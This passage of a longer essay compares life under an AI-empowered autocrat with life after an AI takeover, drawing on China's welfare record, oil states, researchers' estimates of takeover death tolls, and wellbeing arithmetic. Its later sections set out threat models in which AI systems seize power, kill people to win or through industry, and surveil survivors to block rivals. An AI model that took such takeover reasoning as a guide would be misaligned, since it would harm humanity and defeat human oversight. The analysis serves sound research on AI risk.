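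The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is also disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the theory's main tests had not properly separated the size of the coalition from other features of democracy. China does not fit the theory well either, because its leaders depended on a small group at the top of the party and still built schools and clinics for hundreds of millions of people. One plausible explanation is that they needed productive workers more than the theory allows for. If so, China's record is less reassuring about rulers with advanced AI, who would not need a productive workforce.

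### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than taxing their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them export oil. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how a state can become less responsive to its people. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the ruler can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

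Companies found large oil fields off the coast of Equatorial Guinea in the 1990s. By about 2010, the country's income per head rivalled that of some European countries, but life expectancy was still below 60. The son of Teodoro Obiang, who has ruled the country since 1979, bought a mansion in Malibu and one of Michael Jackson's crystal-covered gloves.

But Kuwait and Qatar are also oil monarchies, and their citizens get free or very cheap health care and live to about 80. So a ruler who doesn't need his people's taxes may still look after them. Fear of revolt seems to be part of the reason. In early 2011, after protesters had driven out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, the Saudi king announced roughly $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. A king who could rely on AI to stop any uprising would not have needed to spend it. The Gulf monarchies are also much less generous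 to migrant workers, who make up most of the population in Kuwait and Qatar.

Norway grew rich on oil without becoming less democratic, and its voters still decide how to use the money. But it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and it continued to need its people's work and taxes.

The comparison with oil is too optimistic in one respect, because oil states still need people. They need foreign engineers, who can go home, and soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison and other commanders obeyed, so his refusal didn't prevent the killing. But a ruler with human soldiers has to consider that more of them might refuse next time, which gives him a reason not to treat their families too badly.

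The comparison with oil wealth is too pessimistic about cost. Oil money is limited, so a king who builds a hospital has to pay its doctors with money he could have spent on a palace. If AI makes doctors nearly free, he can have both. Oil wealth also tends to damage a country's other industries, for example by raising the exchange rate, and there is no obvious reason AI wealth would do the same.

### Reasons to provide anyway

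A ruler might keep people well off even if nothing forced him to. Providing for them could cost him as little as one percent of output, the figure assumed in the case for putting living standards first. He might also want people to admire him, or later generations to remember him as the man who ended disease.

Rulers have often spent fortunes to win admiration, but the desire for it is an unreliable basis for a health service. A ruler can get public praise more easily by punishing anyone who withholds it. To get sincere praise, he has to treat people well and let them criticize him when he doesn't. And a ruler who wants to be remembered may prefer building a city on Mars to improving care for the elderly.

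Legitimacy is a more practical motive. A government saves a great deal of money and effort if people obey because they think it deserves to rule. AI police would reduce those savings by making it easier and cheaper to enforce obedience.

The Chinese Communist Party has also promised to share wealth. In *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity*, an excerpt from an August 2021 speech, Xi (2022) says that socialism requires prosperity for everyone. He promises higher pensions, better public services and limits on excessive incomes, and says this prosperity will be basically achieved by the middle of the century. He also gives more practical reasons, saying that growth requires skilled workers, that a wide gap between rich and poor divides society, and that people's happiness will strengthen the party's long-term rule.

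AI could make skilled workers unnecessary, and it could keep order and protect the Chinese Communist Party regardless of how people feel. Xi might still believe in socialism, but there is no guarantee that his successors will.

Xi also says that China must not go overboard with social security, even when it is much richer, and must avoid "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* suggests that the party may simply be worried about its budget, in which case AI wealth could change its attitude, but Xi's warning explicitly covers a future with more money.

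Whether Xi would use advanced AI to keep people well off depends a lot on why he objects to idleness. If he objects because idle people produce less, his objection should disappear once AI does the work. If he thinks idleness is bad for people, he might object more strongly when everyone could be idle. The speech supports both readings, since Xi wants more productive workers and also says that people achieve a happy life through hard work.

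### What China does for workers and pensioners now

Chinese courts have recently sided with workers whom AI replaced. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the best-known case. A man named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of language models, until the models took over his job. His company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan, and when he refused, it dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan in compensation. Zhou sought more and won in arbitration, and the company then lost in two courts.

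Chinese law allows a company to end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or a relocation. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled that replacing someone with AI doesn't count, and that a 40 percent pay cut wasn't a reasonable offer. In an earlier case, a Beijing arbitration panel reasoned that adopting AI to stay competitive is a company's choice, and that the company can't shift the risk to its employees. According to Fortune (2026), the Hangzhou court also said more broadly that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress.

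These rulings do protect people who have contracts, but they only slow replacement. A company can still leave a post empty when someone retires, and Pak (2026), in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, notes that squeezed profits will push companies to look for savings. The rulings also give nobody a claim on the wealth that AI produces. Chinese courts answer to the party, so they can protect workers like Zhou only as long as its leaders approve.

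In October 2026, the government went further and issued guidelines on AI and jobs. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reports that officials must assess the risk to jobs before they approve high-impact AI projects. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) adds that the government wants to control how fast AI spreads in labour-intensive industries and introduce it first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. The government only encourages companies to warn employees in advance. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) also mentions a plan to adapt income distribution to AI, which would matter most in the long run.

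Spending is a better test than guidelines, and China's record on it is mixed. INP-WealthPK's *China allocates 1.25 trillion yuan for pension transfers in 2026* (2026) reports central support for pensions equal to almost one percent of national output. In Xinhua's *China's top economic planner vows more efforts to expand domestic demand* (2026), an official promises public services a larger share of government spending. However, the consultancy Trivium China (2025) points out that officials present such increases as catching up, to avoid the charge of welfarism, and insist that the increases stay within fiscal capacity. Its *Beijing wants to invest in people* (2026) finds that the new five-year plan expands welfare only "on a tiny scale". The plan includes 20 percent more doctors and nurses, but also a good deal of education, and Xi first talked about "investing in people" as a way to raise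 productivity.

Farmers and informal workers in China get little from the pension system. Jia and Zhu report in *Guo Shuqing's Proposal to Reform China's Social Security* (2026) that the basic pension in the scheme covering most of them averages 260 yuan ($39) a month. Adjusted for Chinese prices, that is roughly $2 a day, below the international line for extreme poverty. Most recipients also have some land, savings or children who help them, but Guo, China's former banking regulator, considers the pension far too low to live on.

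Around 180 million older people draw this pension, so doubling it would cost about

$$180 \text{ million} \times 260 \times 12 \approx 560 \text{ billion yuan}$$

a year, or 0.4 percent of China's output. Trivium China blames weak tax revenue for the government's caution. But Guo says that the state is already borrowing more than it can spend on viable projects, and he proposes using some of that money for pensions. The government could apparently afford to do much more for some of its poorest people and has chosen not to. This is a serious problem for the argument that a ruler will provide for people because it is cheap.

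Chinese civil servants have much better pensions than farmers, as selectorate theory would predict, because the party depends on civil servants to run the country. *China's Social Security System Fails to Narrow Inequality, Chinese Scholars Argue* (Jia and Zhu, 2026) describes a paper that proposes raising farmers' pensions and lowering those of civil servants. The paper appeared in a journal of the party's training school, and a co-author sits on the standing committee of the national legislature. So some people inside the system take common prosperity seriously enough to propose that the party's own officials pay for it.

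The Chinese government still needs workers and still fears what millions of unemployed people might do. Its help for people like Zhou may be a sign of goodwill, but a government with no goodwill would give the same help for the sake of stability. The help is therefore little evidence of how the party would treat people who were neither useful nor dangerous, and more evidence of this kind would have the same limitation.

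### Would a secure ruler let people speak?

A ruler who is secure in power might be less generous but more tolerant. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, Delaney hopes for such tolerance. 80,000 Hours also thinks that a ruler who is certain to stay in power has no rational reason to torture dissidents, though he might still do so out of spite or fanaticism.

Some research supports this. Political scientists have repeatedly found that governments repress more when people challenge them, a pattern Christian Davenport calls the "law of coercive responsiveness". China's history fits too. After Mao, the Communist Party kept its monopoly on politics but gave people much more freedom in how they dressed, worked and married, none of which threatened its rule.

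But rulers also repress people to prevent challenges before they arise. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations and still punishes people for watching South Korean television. Xi faced no visible rival when he removed the limit on his terms as president in 2018, and China has since become less free. Neither case settles whether a ruler with decisive power through AI would do the same. Both governments could still fall and may know it, while that ruler would be more secure than any in history.

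Rulers also repress people for reasons other than fear. Xi's speech on common prosperity includes a "non-material" part, in which the party strengthens education in patriotism and socialism, guides public discussion and clears up people's confusion. A ruler who thinks he is improving people's minds may not stop once he feels safe. Since AI makes censorship cheap to run, even a mild wish to correct people's opinions might be enough for him to continue it.

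One selfish reason for rulers to let people talk is that frightened people hide what they think. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which the more a regime represses people, the less its AI can learn from what they say and do, and the worse it works as a tool of control. This might persuade a nervous ruler to loosen censorship, but it is less likely to persuade a secure one, who has less to fear from what people hide.

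Delaney concedes that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything, but people could still talk honestly with their friends and read what they liked. Free speech wouldn't protect their living standards, though. If a villager complained that her clinic had closed, the ruler could read the complaint and leave the clinic closed. If complaints began to draw large crowds, he might stop tolerating them, so people could rely on this freedom only while it had no political effect.

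### Living well by permission

If an autocrat controls advanced AI, people's material welfare is more secure than their political freedom. The ruler might provide houses, medicine and long lives out of slight goodwill, vanity or socialist conviction, and doing so wouldn't weaken his position. Giving people the power to remove him would end his autocracy, so the most political freedom they can hope for is permission to speak.

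But people would keep their material welfare only as long as the ruler allowed it. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that if democracy survives superintelligence, it will survive only because whoever controls the AI allows it. The same applies to a pension. Suppose the engineer has lived comfortably on hers for forty years when a new ruler decides that he wants her city's electricity for computing. She can't strike, because nobody needs her work, and she can't vote against him or rebel against his drones. 80,000 Hours argues more generally that a ruler who begins with good intentions may still be tempted to drop them whenever other people's interests become inconvenient, since nothing would happen to him if he did.

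A ruler could remove this danger by ordering his AI systems to give everyone a fixed share of output and to refuse any later order to reduce it, including his own. People's incomes would then be about as secure as the regime. But he would have to give up some of his power for people who could offer him nothing in return.

The economist Cai Fang, quoted in Yicai Global, wants China to prepare its institutions before AI affects employment. Rulers' incentives are another reason to act early, because workers will have much less to bargain with once AI has replaced them and rulers no longer need their work.

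## What an AI takeover would mean for people alive at the time

Most of the autocrat's subjects survive, but they live well only if the autocrat allows it. Whether their future is better than an AI takeover depends on how many people would survive the takeover and how the survivors would live.

Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so every estimate of the death toll is a judgement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who put a number on doom are "just giving you their gut feeling". The estimates are still useful when forecasters explain their reasoning, because readers can then see which assumption the forecasters disagree about.

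In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he calls "pretty low-effort notes", Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about 50 percent of living people in expectation, and that humanity would die out in about 25 percent of takeovers. The first figure is an average over possible outcomes, so a coin toss between everyone living and everyone dying would also give 50 percent. Greenblatt defines death broadly, counting people as dead if an AI rewires their brains so that they approve of it.

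### Three routes to death

AI systems might kill people to win. Greenblatt thinks weaker systems are more likely to do this, because they can't otherwise be confident of success. Failed attempts could also kill many people. But an AI might spare people because it needs human allies for a while. Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't wipe everyone out, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction.

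People might also die as a by-product of industry. After a takeover, AI systems might build factories and power plants so fast that they boil the oceans or strip the Earth of living things for energy and material. Greenblatt estimates a 25 percent chance that this kills a large share of people, including a 15 percent chance of extinction.

Finally, an AI might want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. Its training data contains so much about humans that it could develop odd preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, and estimates an 8 percent chance that it causes many deaths and a 4 percent chance that it causes extinction.

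Together the three routes give roughly a 25 percent chance of extinction. He guesses that about 35 percent of people would die on average in the other 75 percent of cases, so expected deaths are

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51.$$

### The price of sparing people

An AI that cared nothing for people would let its industry kill them. But Greenblatt thinks that keeping them alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. The AI would permanently lose some resources, mainly because the universe is expanding and a few distant galaxies would move out of reach during the delay. He estimates this loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems would eventually have. An AI could give up even less, perhaps a trillionth, by keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled, or by scanning their brains and running them as software.

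In the comments on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that a trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, far less than people spend on protecting the environment or honouring gods they doubt exist.

The case for a generous autocrat has the same structure, but the ruler would give up about one percent of output, more than ten million times the share an AI would have to give up. Both arguments fail if whoever is in power doesn't care about people at all. Even a government that cares somewhat may not help people when doing so is cheap, as the pensions of Chinese farmers show.

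Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85 percent. It might care a little itself, or others might make it worth its while, such as aliens it expects to meet and trade with. But he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month matters to it. It might be racing other AI systems, so that whichever one stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or it might simply never get round to it, as people rarely do with their tiniest priorities. The chance that slight care exists and is enough is therefore

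$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68.$$

That leaves 32 percent, which Greenblatt reduces to 25 percent because an AI might care a good deal about people or might not want to expand quickly. Christiano worries most about AI systems racing each other, because a few days' delay would make almost no difference to them as a group but could cause one of them to lose a war.

### Why slight care might save nobody

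Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are far more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They don't claim to be certain, and compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

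They agree that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce its energy by about 0.000000045 percent. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI likewise wouldn't leave the gap unless it wanted to.

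Greenblatt's AI cares about humans at least slightly, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a second argument. Their *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI would have to care in exactly the right way. Suppose it wants "free people getting what they want" and spends a billionth of the universe on that. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might count worms as people and build a paradise for them. Or it might copy everyone's brain into a computer and leave the copies alone. The first copy to master the system would then rule the others forever, so the survivors of the takeover would still live under an autocrat.

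An AI that wanted to keep people might also change them to suit its other preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* that people who love nature might still want to alter the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living flesh. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly remove their loneliness, or their music. It would also have no practical reason to keep them as they are, since humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, according to *Resources for Chapter 5*.

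Some of this disagreement is about what counts as death. Soares told Christiano that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but that he counts people as dead if the AI replaces them with an improved imitation. But Greenblatt also counts drastic changes as death, so differing definitions can't explain most of the disagreement.

Most of it comes from the 85 percent. One commenter on Greenblatt's post shares many of his intuitions but can't honestly give more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little, and most of that depends on aliens. If the rest of Greenblatt's calculation stays the same, the chance that slight care saves people from industrial expansion falls to

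$$0.15 \times 0.80 = 0.12.$$

It therefore fails 88 percent of the time instead of 32. Changing this guess alone brings Greenblatt's estimate close to the book's.

There is little evidence to settle whether an AI that took over would care about people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) suggests that training on human writing might leave AI systems with about as much concern for humanity as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system's good behaviour in training reveals little about what it would do once it could reshape the world. That is a fair warning, but it is also a reason to doubt confident claims that such a system wouldn't care at all. In the 2023 discussion, Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would have a 50 percent chance of killing more than 99 percent of people. He lowered this to about a third after thinking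 "a bit more", and later to 20 percent.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), a page of short LessWrong posts, Levin estimates that an AI takeover would, in expectation, kill about 89 percent of people. He thinks a superintelligent AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. For example, if people learned that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight, and they would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies can keep deaths low for a while, but deaths rise very fast once these fail. Levin compares this pattern to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill a middling share.

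Levin also doubts that an AI would weigh human lives against galaxies. He says that when today's systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. An AI like that might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

However, his 89 percent is less far from Greenblatt's 50 than it looks. Levin gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence wipes out humanity or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. He doesn't show how he gets from there to 89, but the number comes out if only the deadlier 37 percent count as takeovers and half of all people die in the middling cases:

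$$\frac{29 + 4}{29 + 8} \approx 0.89.$$

A takeover that kills hardly anyone then has no effect on the result. If 29 of the 63 points were bloodless takeovers, expected deaths would be 33/66, or 50 percent. So Levin and Greenblatt may disagree more about how often superintelligence would seize power without killing people than about how deadly it is.

Historical analogies suggest that humans are much more likely to lose control to AI than to be driven extinct by it. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) looks at cases such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how one combines these cases, they give an average chance of 0.03 to 4 percent that AI causes human extinction by 2070, but 16 to 26 percent that it comes to control the resources humans control now. Choosing which cases resemble advanced AI is a judgement too, so these numbers aren't much more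 reliable than the others.

### How the survivors would live

The material welfare of survivors could be almost anything. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists possibilities from a thousand people in a space station to rapidly rising welfare for everyone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a hopeful view, arguing that if AI systems kept humanity alive at all, a superintelligence could give people very good lives with even a tiny share of the systems' resources. It also argues that AI systems would have no reason to exploit people the way people exploit farm animals for meat, because a superintelligence wouldn't want anything that humans produce.

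One commenter on that post thinks the balance is very fragile, because people would die out if AI systems valued them slightly less and would have some real power if AI systems valued them slightly more. Someone replying in the thread admits that a stingy AI could let everyone die and rebuild humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. That might preserve humanity's future, but it would not help people alive at the time.

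Survivors would have no share in governing the world, because a takeover by definition gives AI systems effectively all power. They might keep, lose or gain personal liberty. *Quick polls on AGI doom* describes two bloodless takeovers in which people quickly become better off. In one, the AI runs a surveillance state so that nobody can build a rival AI or settle space. In the other, it prevents both with little interference. About 80 percent of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom, though such a small group of volunteers can't represent anyone else. One commenter thought people who are powerless, worthless and in the way "just end up dead", so such arrangements couldn't last.

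According to Bales, how much an AI would restrict people depends largely on the scope of its goals. If it aims to get as much as possible of something, everywhere and forever, it might repress people heavily to prevent even slight interference. With more modest goals, it might only keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Bales also thinks an AI has most reason to control people when it is strong enough to do so but still weak enough to benefit from their work or be threatened by their anger. A much stronger AI might leave them alone, so survivors could be least free in the early years.

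An AI that nobody could talk out of power would have no obvious reason to censor newspapers, whereas a ruling party may want people to believe in it even when its power is secure. But an AI would have good reason to watch anyone who could build a competitor. It could probably do so, since one commenter on Soares's post thinks that even several superintelligent police officers per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. The engineer might be free to criticise her rulers but not to write software. A prisoner in Xinjiang might gain a great deal of liberty if the AI had no interest in keeping the camps open, while a journalist in Denmark could at best keep the liberty she already had.

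### A loss in both futures

Almost everyone would be without self-government whether an autocrat or an AI took control. Most people alive today have no free elections to lose, and the rest would lose theirs either way. The loss of self-government is therefore a reason to prefer the autocrat only if the loss would be greater or harder to reverse under an AI, or if the AI would be a worse ruler.

An AI takeover would mean a greater loss of political freedom than autocracy in the sense that no human would be left in charge of civilisation, but that makes little difference to anyone outside the ruling circle. Ordinary people might even have more say under AI rule. Bales imagines that humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People on Earth could then elect governments to run their schools and courts, which the autocrat's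 subjects could not do. If they could do so only because the AI systems let them, Pettit would say that they were still dominated, just as a colony is dominated even when its empire mostly leaves it alone.

An AI takeover would probably be harder to reverse than an autocrat's rule. An autocrat might change his mind, or die before he had secured his regime, and his successors might allow elections, as Taiwan's rulers did. AI systems don't age, and Soares argues that they would have a lasting reason to keep people weak, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. But a ruler can use AI to make his own regime nearly as permanent, which would remove most of this difference.

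Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. If AI systems displaced a cruel autocrat, his subjects would lose no self-government, and those who survived might be freer than before. If the autocrat was mild, his subjects would go from a ruler whose habits they knew to AI systems with goals nobody intended.

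## How each theory of wellbeing ranks the two futures

For someone alive at the time, the choice between an autocrat and an AI takeover depends on her chance of surviving the takeover, how well she would live afterwards, and how much the autocrat's rule would harm her. Simple arithmetic shows how these factors trade off. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured most of them.

Let a year of good, free life be worth 1 and a year of being dead 0. Under the autocrat everyone lives in comfort but loses $f$ through unfreedom, so a year is worth $1-f$. A person survives the takeover with probability $s$, and each year is then worth $1-g$, where $g$ covers everything a survivor has lost, whether freedom, comfort or family. The autocrat's future is better for her if

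$$1-f > s(1-g).$$

Greenblatt guesses that half of all people would die, so $s=0.5$. If survivors lose nothing ($g=0$), the two futures are equally good at $f=0.5$, so autocracy is better for her as long as unfreedom takes away less than half of what makes a year worth living. Levin estimates that 89 percent would die, which lowers $s$ to 0.11 and raises the break-even point to $f=0.89$.

The break-even $f$ is 0.25 if a takeover would kill 25 percent of people and 0.90 if it would kill 90 percent, so the death toll matters a good deal for this comparison. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt doubts that this difference in deaths should change anyone's actions much.

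Setting $g$ to zero makes the AI takeover look better than it would be. If half of humanity dies, a typical survivor has lost about half the people she loves, and she can't vote the AI out either. If survivors are exactly as badly off as the autocrat's subjects ($g=f$), the autocrat's future scores $1-f$ and the takeover scores a fraction of that, so the autocrat's future wins for every $f$ below 1. The order reverses only when $f$ is above 1, meaning that life is worse than being dead, because the takeover ends some of those lives.

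So if life under the autocrat is worth living, a takeover can be better only if its survivors live much better than his subjects would. Their lives have to be more than twice as good if the chance of survival is 50 percent, and about nine times as good if it is Levin's 11 percent.

The autocrat might also turn out to be cruel, and $f$ has to include that risk. If there is a 90 percent chance of a mild ruler with $f=0.1$ and a 10 percent chance of a cruel one with $f=3$, the average is 0.39. If the chance of a cruel ruler is 15 percent, the average rises to about 0.54. A takeover with an even chance of survival and no losses for survivors is then the better bet.

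### From hedonism to domination

Hedonists can use the formula as it stands, because they think wellbeing is a quantity of one thing. For the engineer who is not allowed to criticise her government, $f$ is only the worry and boredom that censorship causes her. If $f$ is 0.05 and she has an even chance of surviving a takeover, the takeover is better for her only if a survivor's year is worth more than 1.9, nearly twice as much as a good, free year.

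MacAskill and Moorhouse write for Forethought that a life designed more and more for pleasure might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any meaningful preferences left. If that bliss were intense enough, a hedonist should prefer a takeover that gave it to half of humanity over an ordinary comfortable autocracy. But an autocrat with the same technology could offer it to everyone.

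A desire theorist may think that people in this state have lost nearly everything. Greenblatt counts forced changes of this kind as deaths, so the survival rate $s$ also depends on the theory of wellbeing. Greenblatt counts 50 people in every hundred as dead. If 10 of those 50 were in fact alive and blissful, a hedonist should set $s$ at 0.6.

On desire theory, the survey prices for free elections give a rough idea of $f$. Turning a price into $f$ requires an assumption about how wellbeing rises with income and another about where life stops being worth living. Say that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income and reaches zero at a fiftieth of the average. Someone on an average income who would need a raise of $r$ to make up for losing elections then has

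$$f = \frac{\ln(1+r)}{\ln 50},$$

which is 0.06 at urban China's median price of 27 percent of average income, 0.20 at the American 119 percent and 0.25 at the Argentine 170 percent. All three are well below 0.5.

These figures cover only elections, which is a reason to raise them. A weaker reason is that life might already be worth nothing at a quarter of the average income. That would make the American figure 0.57 and the Argentine one 0.72, but hardly anyone thinks an American on that income would be just as well off dead.

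If only actual desires count, adaptive preferences lower $f$ further. Counting informed desires may raise it, but even if better information tripled the Chinese figure, it would be only about 0.18. At an even chance of survival, the ranking would reverse only if informed people wanted political freedom about as much as everything else in life combined, and the AI allowed them that freedom.

Objective list theorists have to decide how much each good counts and also how the goods combine. Take a list of five equally important goods: health, pleasure, friendship, knowledge and autonomy. The autocrat leaves the first three alone and halves the other two. If wellbeing is the average of the five, a year is worth 0.8 and $f$ is 0.2. But someone might think that a life with no autonomy at all is worthless however pleasant it is, and therefore multiply the goods:

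$$1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

Multiplying makes freedom matter much more. Now $f$ is 0.75, which is above the break-even point of 0.5, so an AI that killed half of humanity and left the rest free would be better than the autocrat. But an AI that also halved the same two goods for the survivors would be worse than him.

Nussbaum's capabilities can't be added up like this, because more of one doesn't make up for the lack of another, but we can still use them to rank the two futures in some cases. If the survivors of an AI takeover are no freer than the autocrat's subjects and no better off in other ways, then nobody gains any capability from the takeover and billions of people lose all of theirs, so the autocrat's future is better whatever weight each capability gets. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also take seriously the possibility that a takeover would leave people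 alive but unable to flourish, which would strengthen this conclusion.

The two futures are harder to rank if the AI lets survivors speak freely and run their own towns. Some people then have a capability the autocrat would have denied them, and others are dead. Nussbaum's thresholds alone don't determine which future is better. Sen would leave the weighting of capabilities to public discussion, which people would have to hold before either future began.

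Domination doesn't belong in $f$ at all, because it need not make anyone's life worse. Someone who wants to include Pettit's objection to it could subtract a separate penalty $d$ for each year that a person lives under a master:

$$1-f-d > s(1-g-d).$$

The AI would be as much a master as the autocrat, so $d$ appears on both sides, which has the same effect as increasing $f$ and $g$ equally. If survivors are as badly off as the autocrat's subjects, the ranking reverses only when $f+d$ is above 1, which would mean that a comfortable life under a master is worse than death.

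A person might feel less insulted by an AI's power than by another human's, just as she might mind being snowed in less than being under house arrest. If only the human ruler's power counts as domination, $d$ disappears from the right-hand side. With $f$ and $g$ both at 0.1 and an even chance of survival, the takeover is then better if $d$ is above 0.45. Pettit gives no such number, and some republicans would refuse to give domination a numerical weight.

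### A persecuted minority

So far, $f$ has described someone the autocrat mostly leaves alone. Suppose that it is 0.2 for most people but 0.8 for a minority he distrusts, and that an AI would treat all its survivors alike, with $g$ at 0.2. With an even chance of survival, the two groups rank the futures differently:

- For the majority, a year is worth 0.8 under the autocrat and $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ under the takeover.
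- For the minority, a year is worth 0.2 under the autocrat and 0.4 under the takeover.

The takeover is better for the minority whenever the chance of survival is above 25 percent. At Levin's 11 percent, even they are better off under the autocrat.

A utilitarian who adds up gains and losses would prefer the autocrat as long as he persecuted less than two-thirds of the population. Anyone who thinks that small benefits to many people can't justify terrible treatment of a few will find this hard to accept, although the majority's benefit here is large, because half of them would otherwise die.

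For someone under torture, $f$ may be above 1, and any takeover that leaves survivors with lives worth living is then better for her. So is certain death, if the torture never ends. How long the persecution lasts therefore matters a great deal. A person who spends two years in a camp, each worth minus 1, and the next 48 at 0.7 has an average of

$$\frac{2 \times (-1) + 48 \times 0.7}{50} \approx 0.63.$$

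That is a terrible injury to her, but her life as a whole is still clearly worth living. However, a ruler who could never lose power would have no need to let her out.

The formula compares what is good for the victim, which may differ from what she would choose. A prisoner might prefer the autocrat because she doesn't want half of her children's generation to die, even though a takeover would be better for her.

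### Adding future people

On a person-affecting view, the comparison could cover only the people alive at the time, but on the total view this would leave out nearly everyone who matters. Suppose a whole good, free life has a value of 1 and the best attainable future has a value of 100 trillion. If the autocrat would realise 5 percent of that value and the AI systems 1 percent, his future would be worth 5 trillion good, free lives, 4 trillion more than theirs.

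The gap for people alive today is tiny by comparison. If their lives would be worth 0.9 under the autocrat and 0.5 on average in a takeover, he is better for them by

$$8 \text{ billion} \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 3.2 \text{ billion lives}.$$

The long-run gap is 1,250 times as large. If the shares are reversed, with 1 percent for the autocrat and 5 percent for the AI, the takeover is better on the total view, even if it kills everyone. The fate of people now alive could change the ranking only if the two shares differed by less than about 0.003 percentage points. Greenblatt's doubt that the death toll should affect decisions makes much more sense on this view.

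The 2026 LessWrong post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues for giving the autocrat the larger share on the grounds that he is human. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what someone would want if they were wiser, knew all the facts and had thought for a very long time. The post suggests that most people, including most bad ones, would probably then want a world full of flourishing beings who were happy in recognisably human ways. Even a vengeful ruler who tortured his enemies forever on Earth could leave the other galaxies alone, since ruining those too would mean creating new people to torture.

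A real ruler might never do all that thinking. Commenters also objected strongly to the post. One thinks a future in which Putin gets AGI would be worse on average than extinction, because some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake. He or she adds that a selfish ruler might store most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small group of people around him, at his mercy. His cruelty would then be on about the same scale as any good he did.

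Forethought leans towards thinking that human takeover would be worse than AI takeover. Developers whose AI seized power would have failed to make it obedient, but they may still have given it fairly decent goals, because obedience and goals are separate parts of its training. An AI able to seize power would also be less likely than a human to make enormous mistakes, for example in handling threats, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too. Forethought concedes that people know roughly what humans want, whereas future AI systems could have almost any goals, and the systems that seize power would tend to be the ones with worse goals.

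The risk of a sadistic ruler matters less than one might expect, unless sadists are especially likely to gain power. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, another 2026 post on the subject, guesses that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy. Suppose one ruler in a hundred is a sadist and the others realise 5 percent of the attainable value. The average falls below the AI's 1 percent only if the sadist's future is about four times as bad as the best future is good. If one ruler in ten is a sadist, about a third as bad is enough.

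These shares also assume that value keeps growing with resources. According to Forethought, some moral views are much easier to satisfy. If one galaxy of happy people is nearly as good as a billion such galaxies, either a ruler or an AI could achieve most of the possible value by setting aside one galaxy. The ranking would then depend on which of them was more likely to do so.

### When the theories disagree

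Someone who isn't sure which theory is right can easily rank the futures if every theory she takes seriously favours the autocrat, but it is harder if the theories disagree. For example, she might be 90 percent confident in a person-affecting view and 10 percent confident in the total view, and expect the AI to realise 5 percent of the attainable value and the autocrat 1 percent. The person-affecting view would then favour the autocrat by 3.2 billion lives, and the total view would favour the AI takeover by about 4 trillion.

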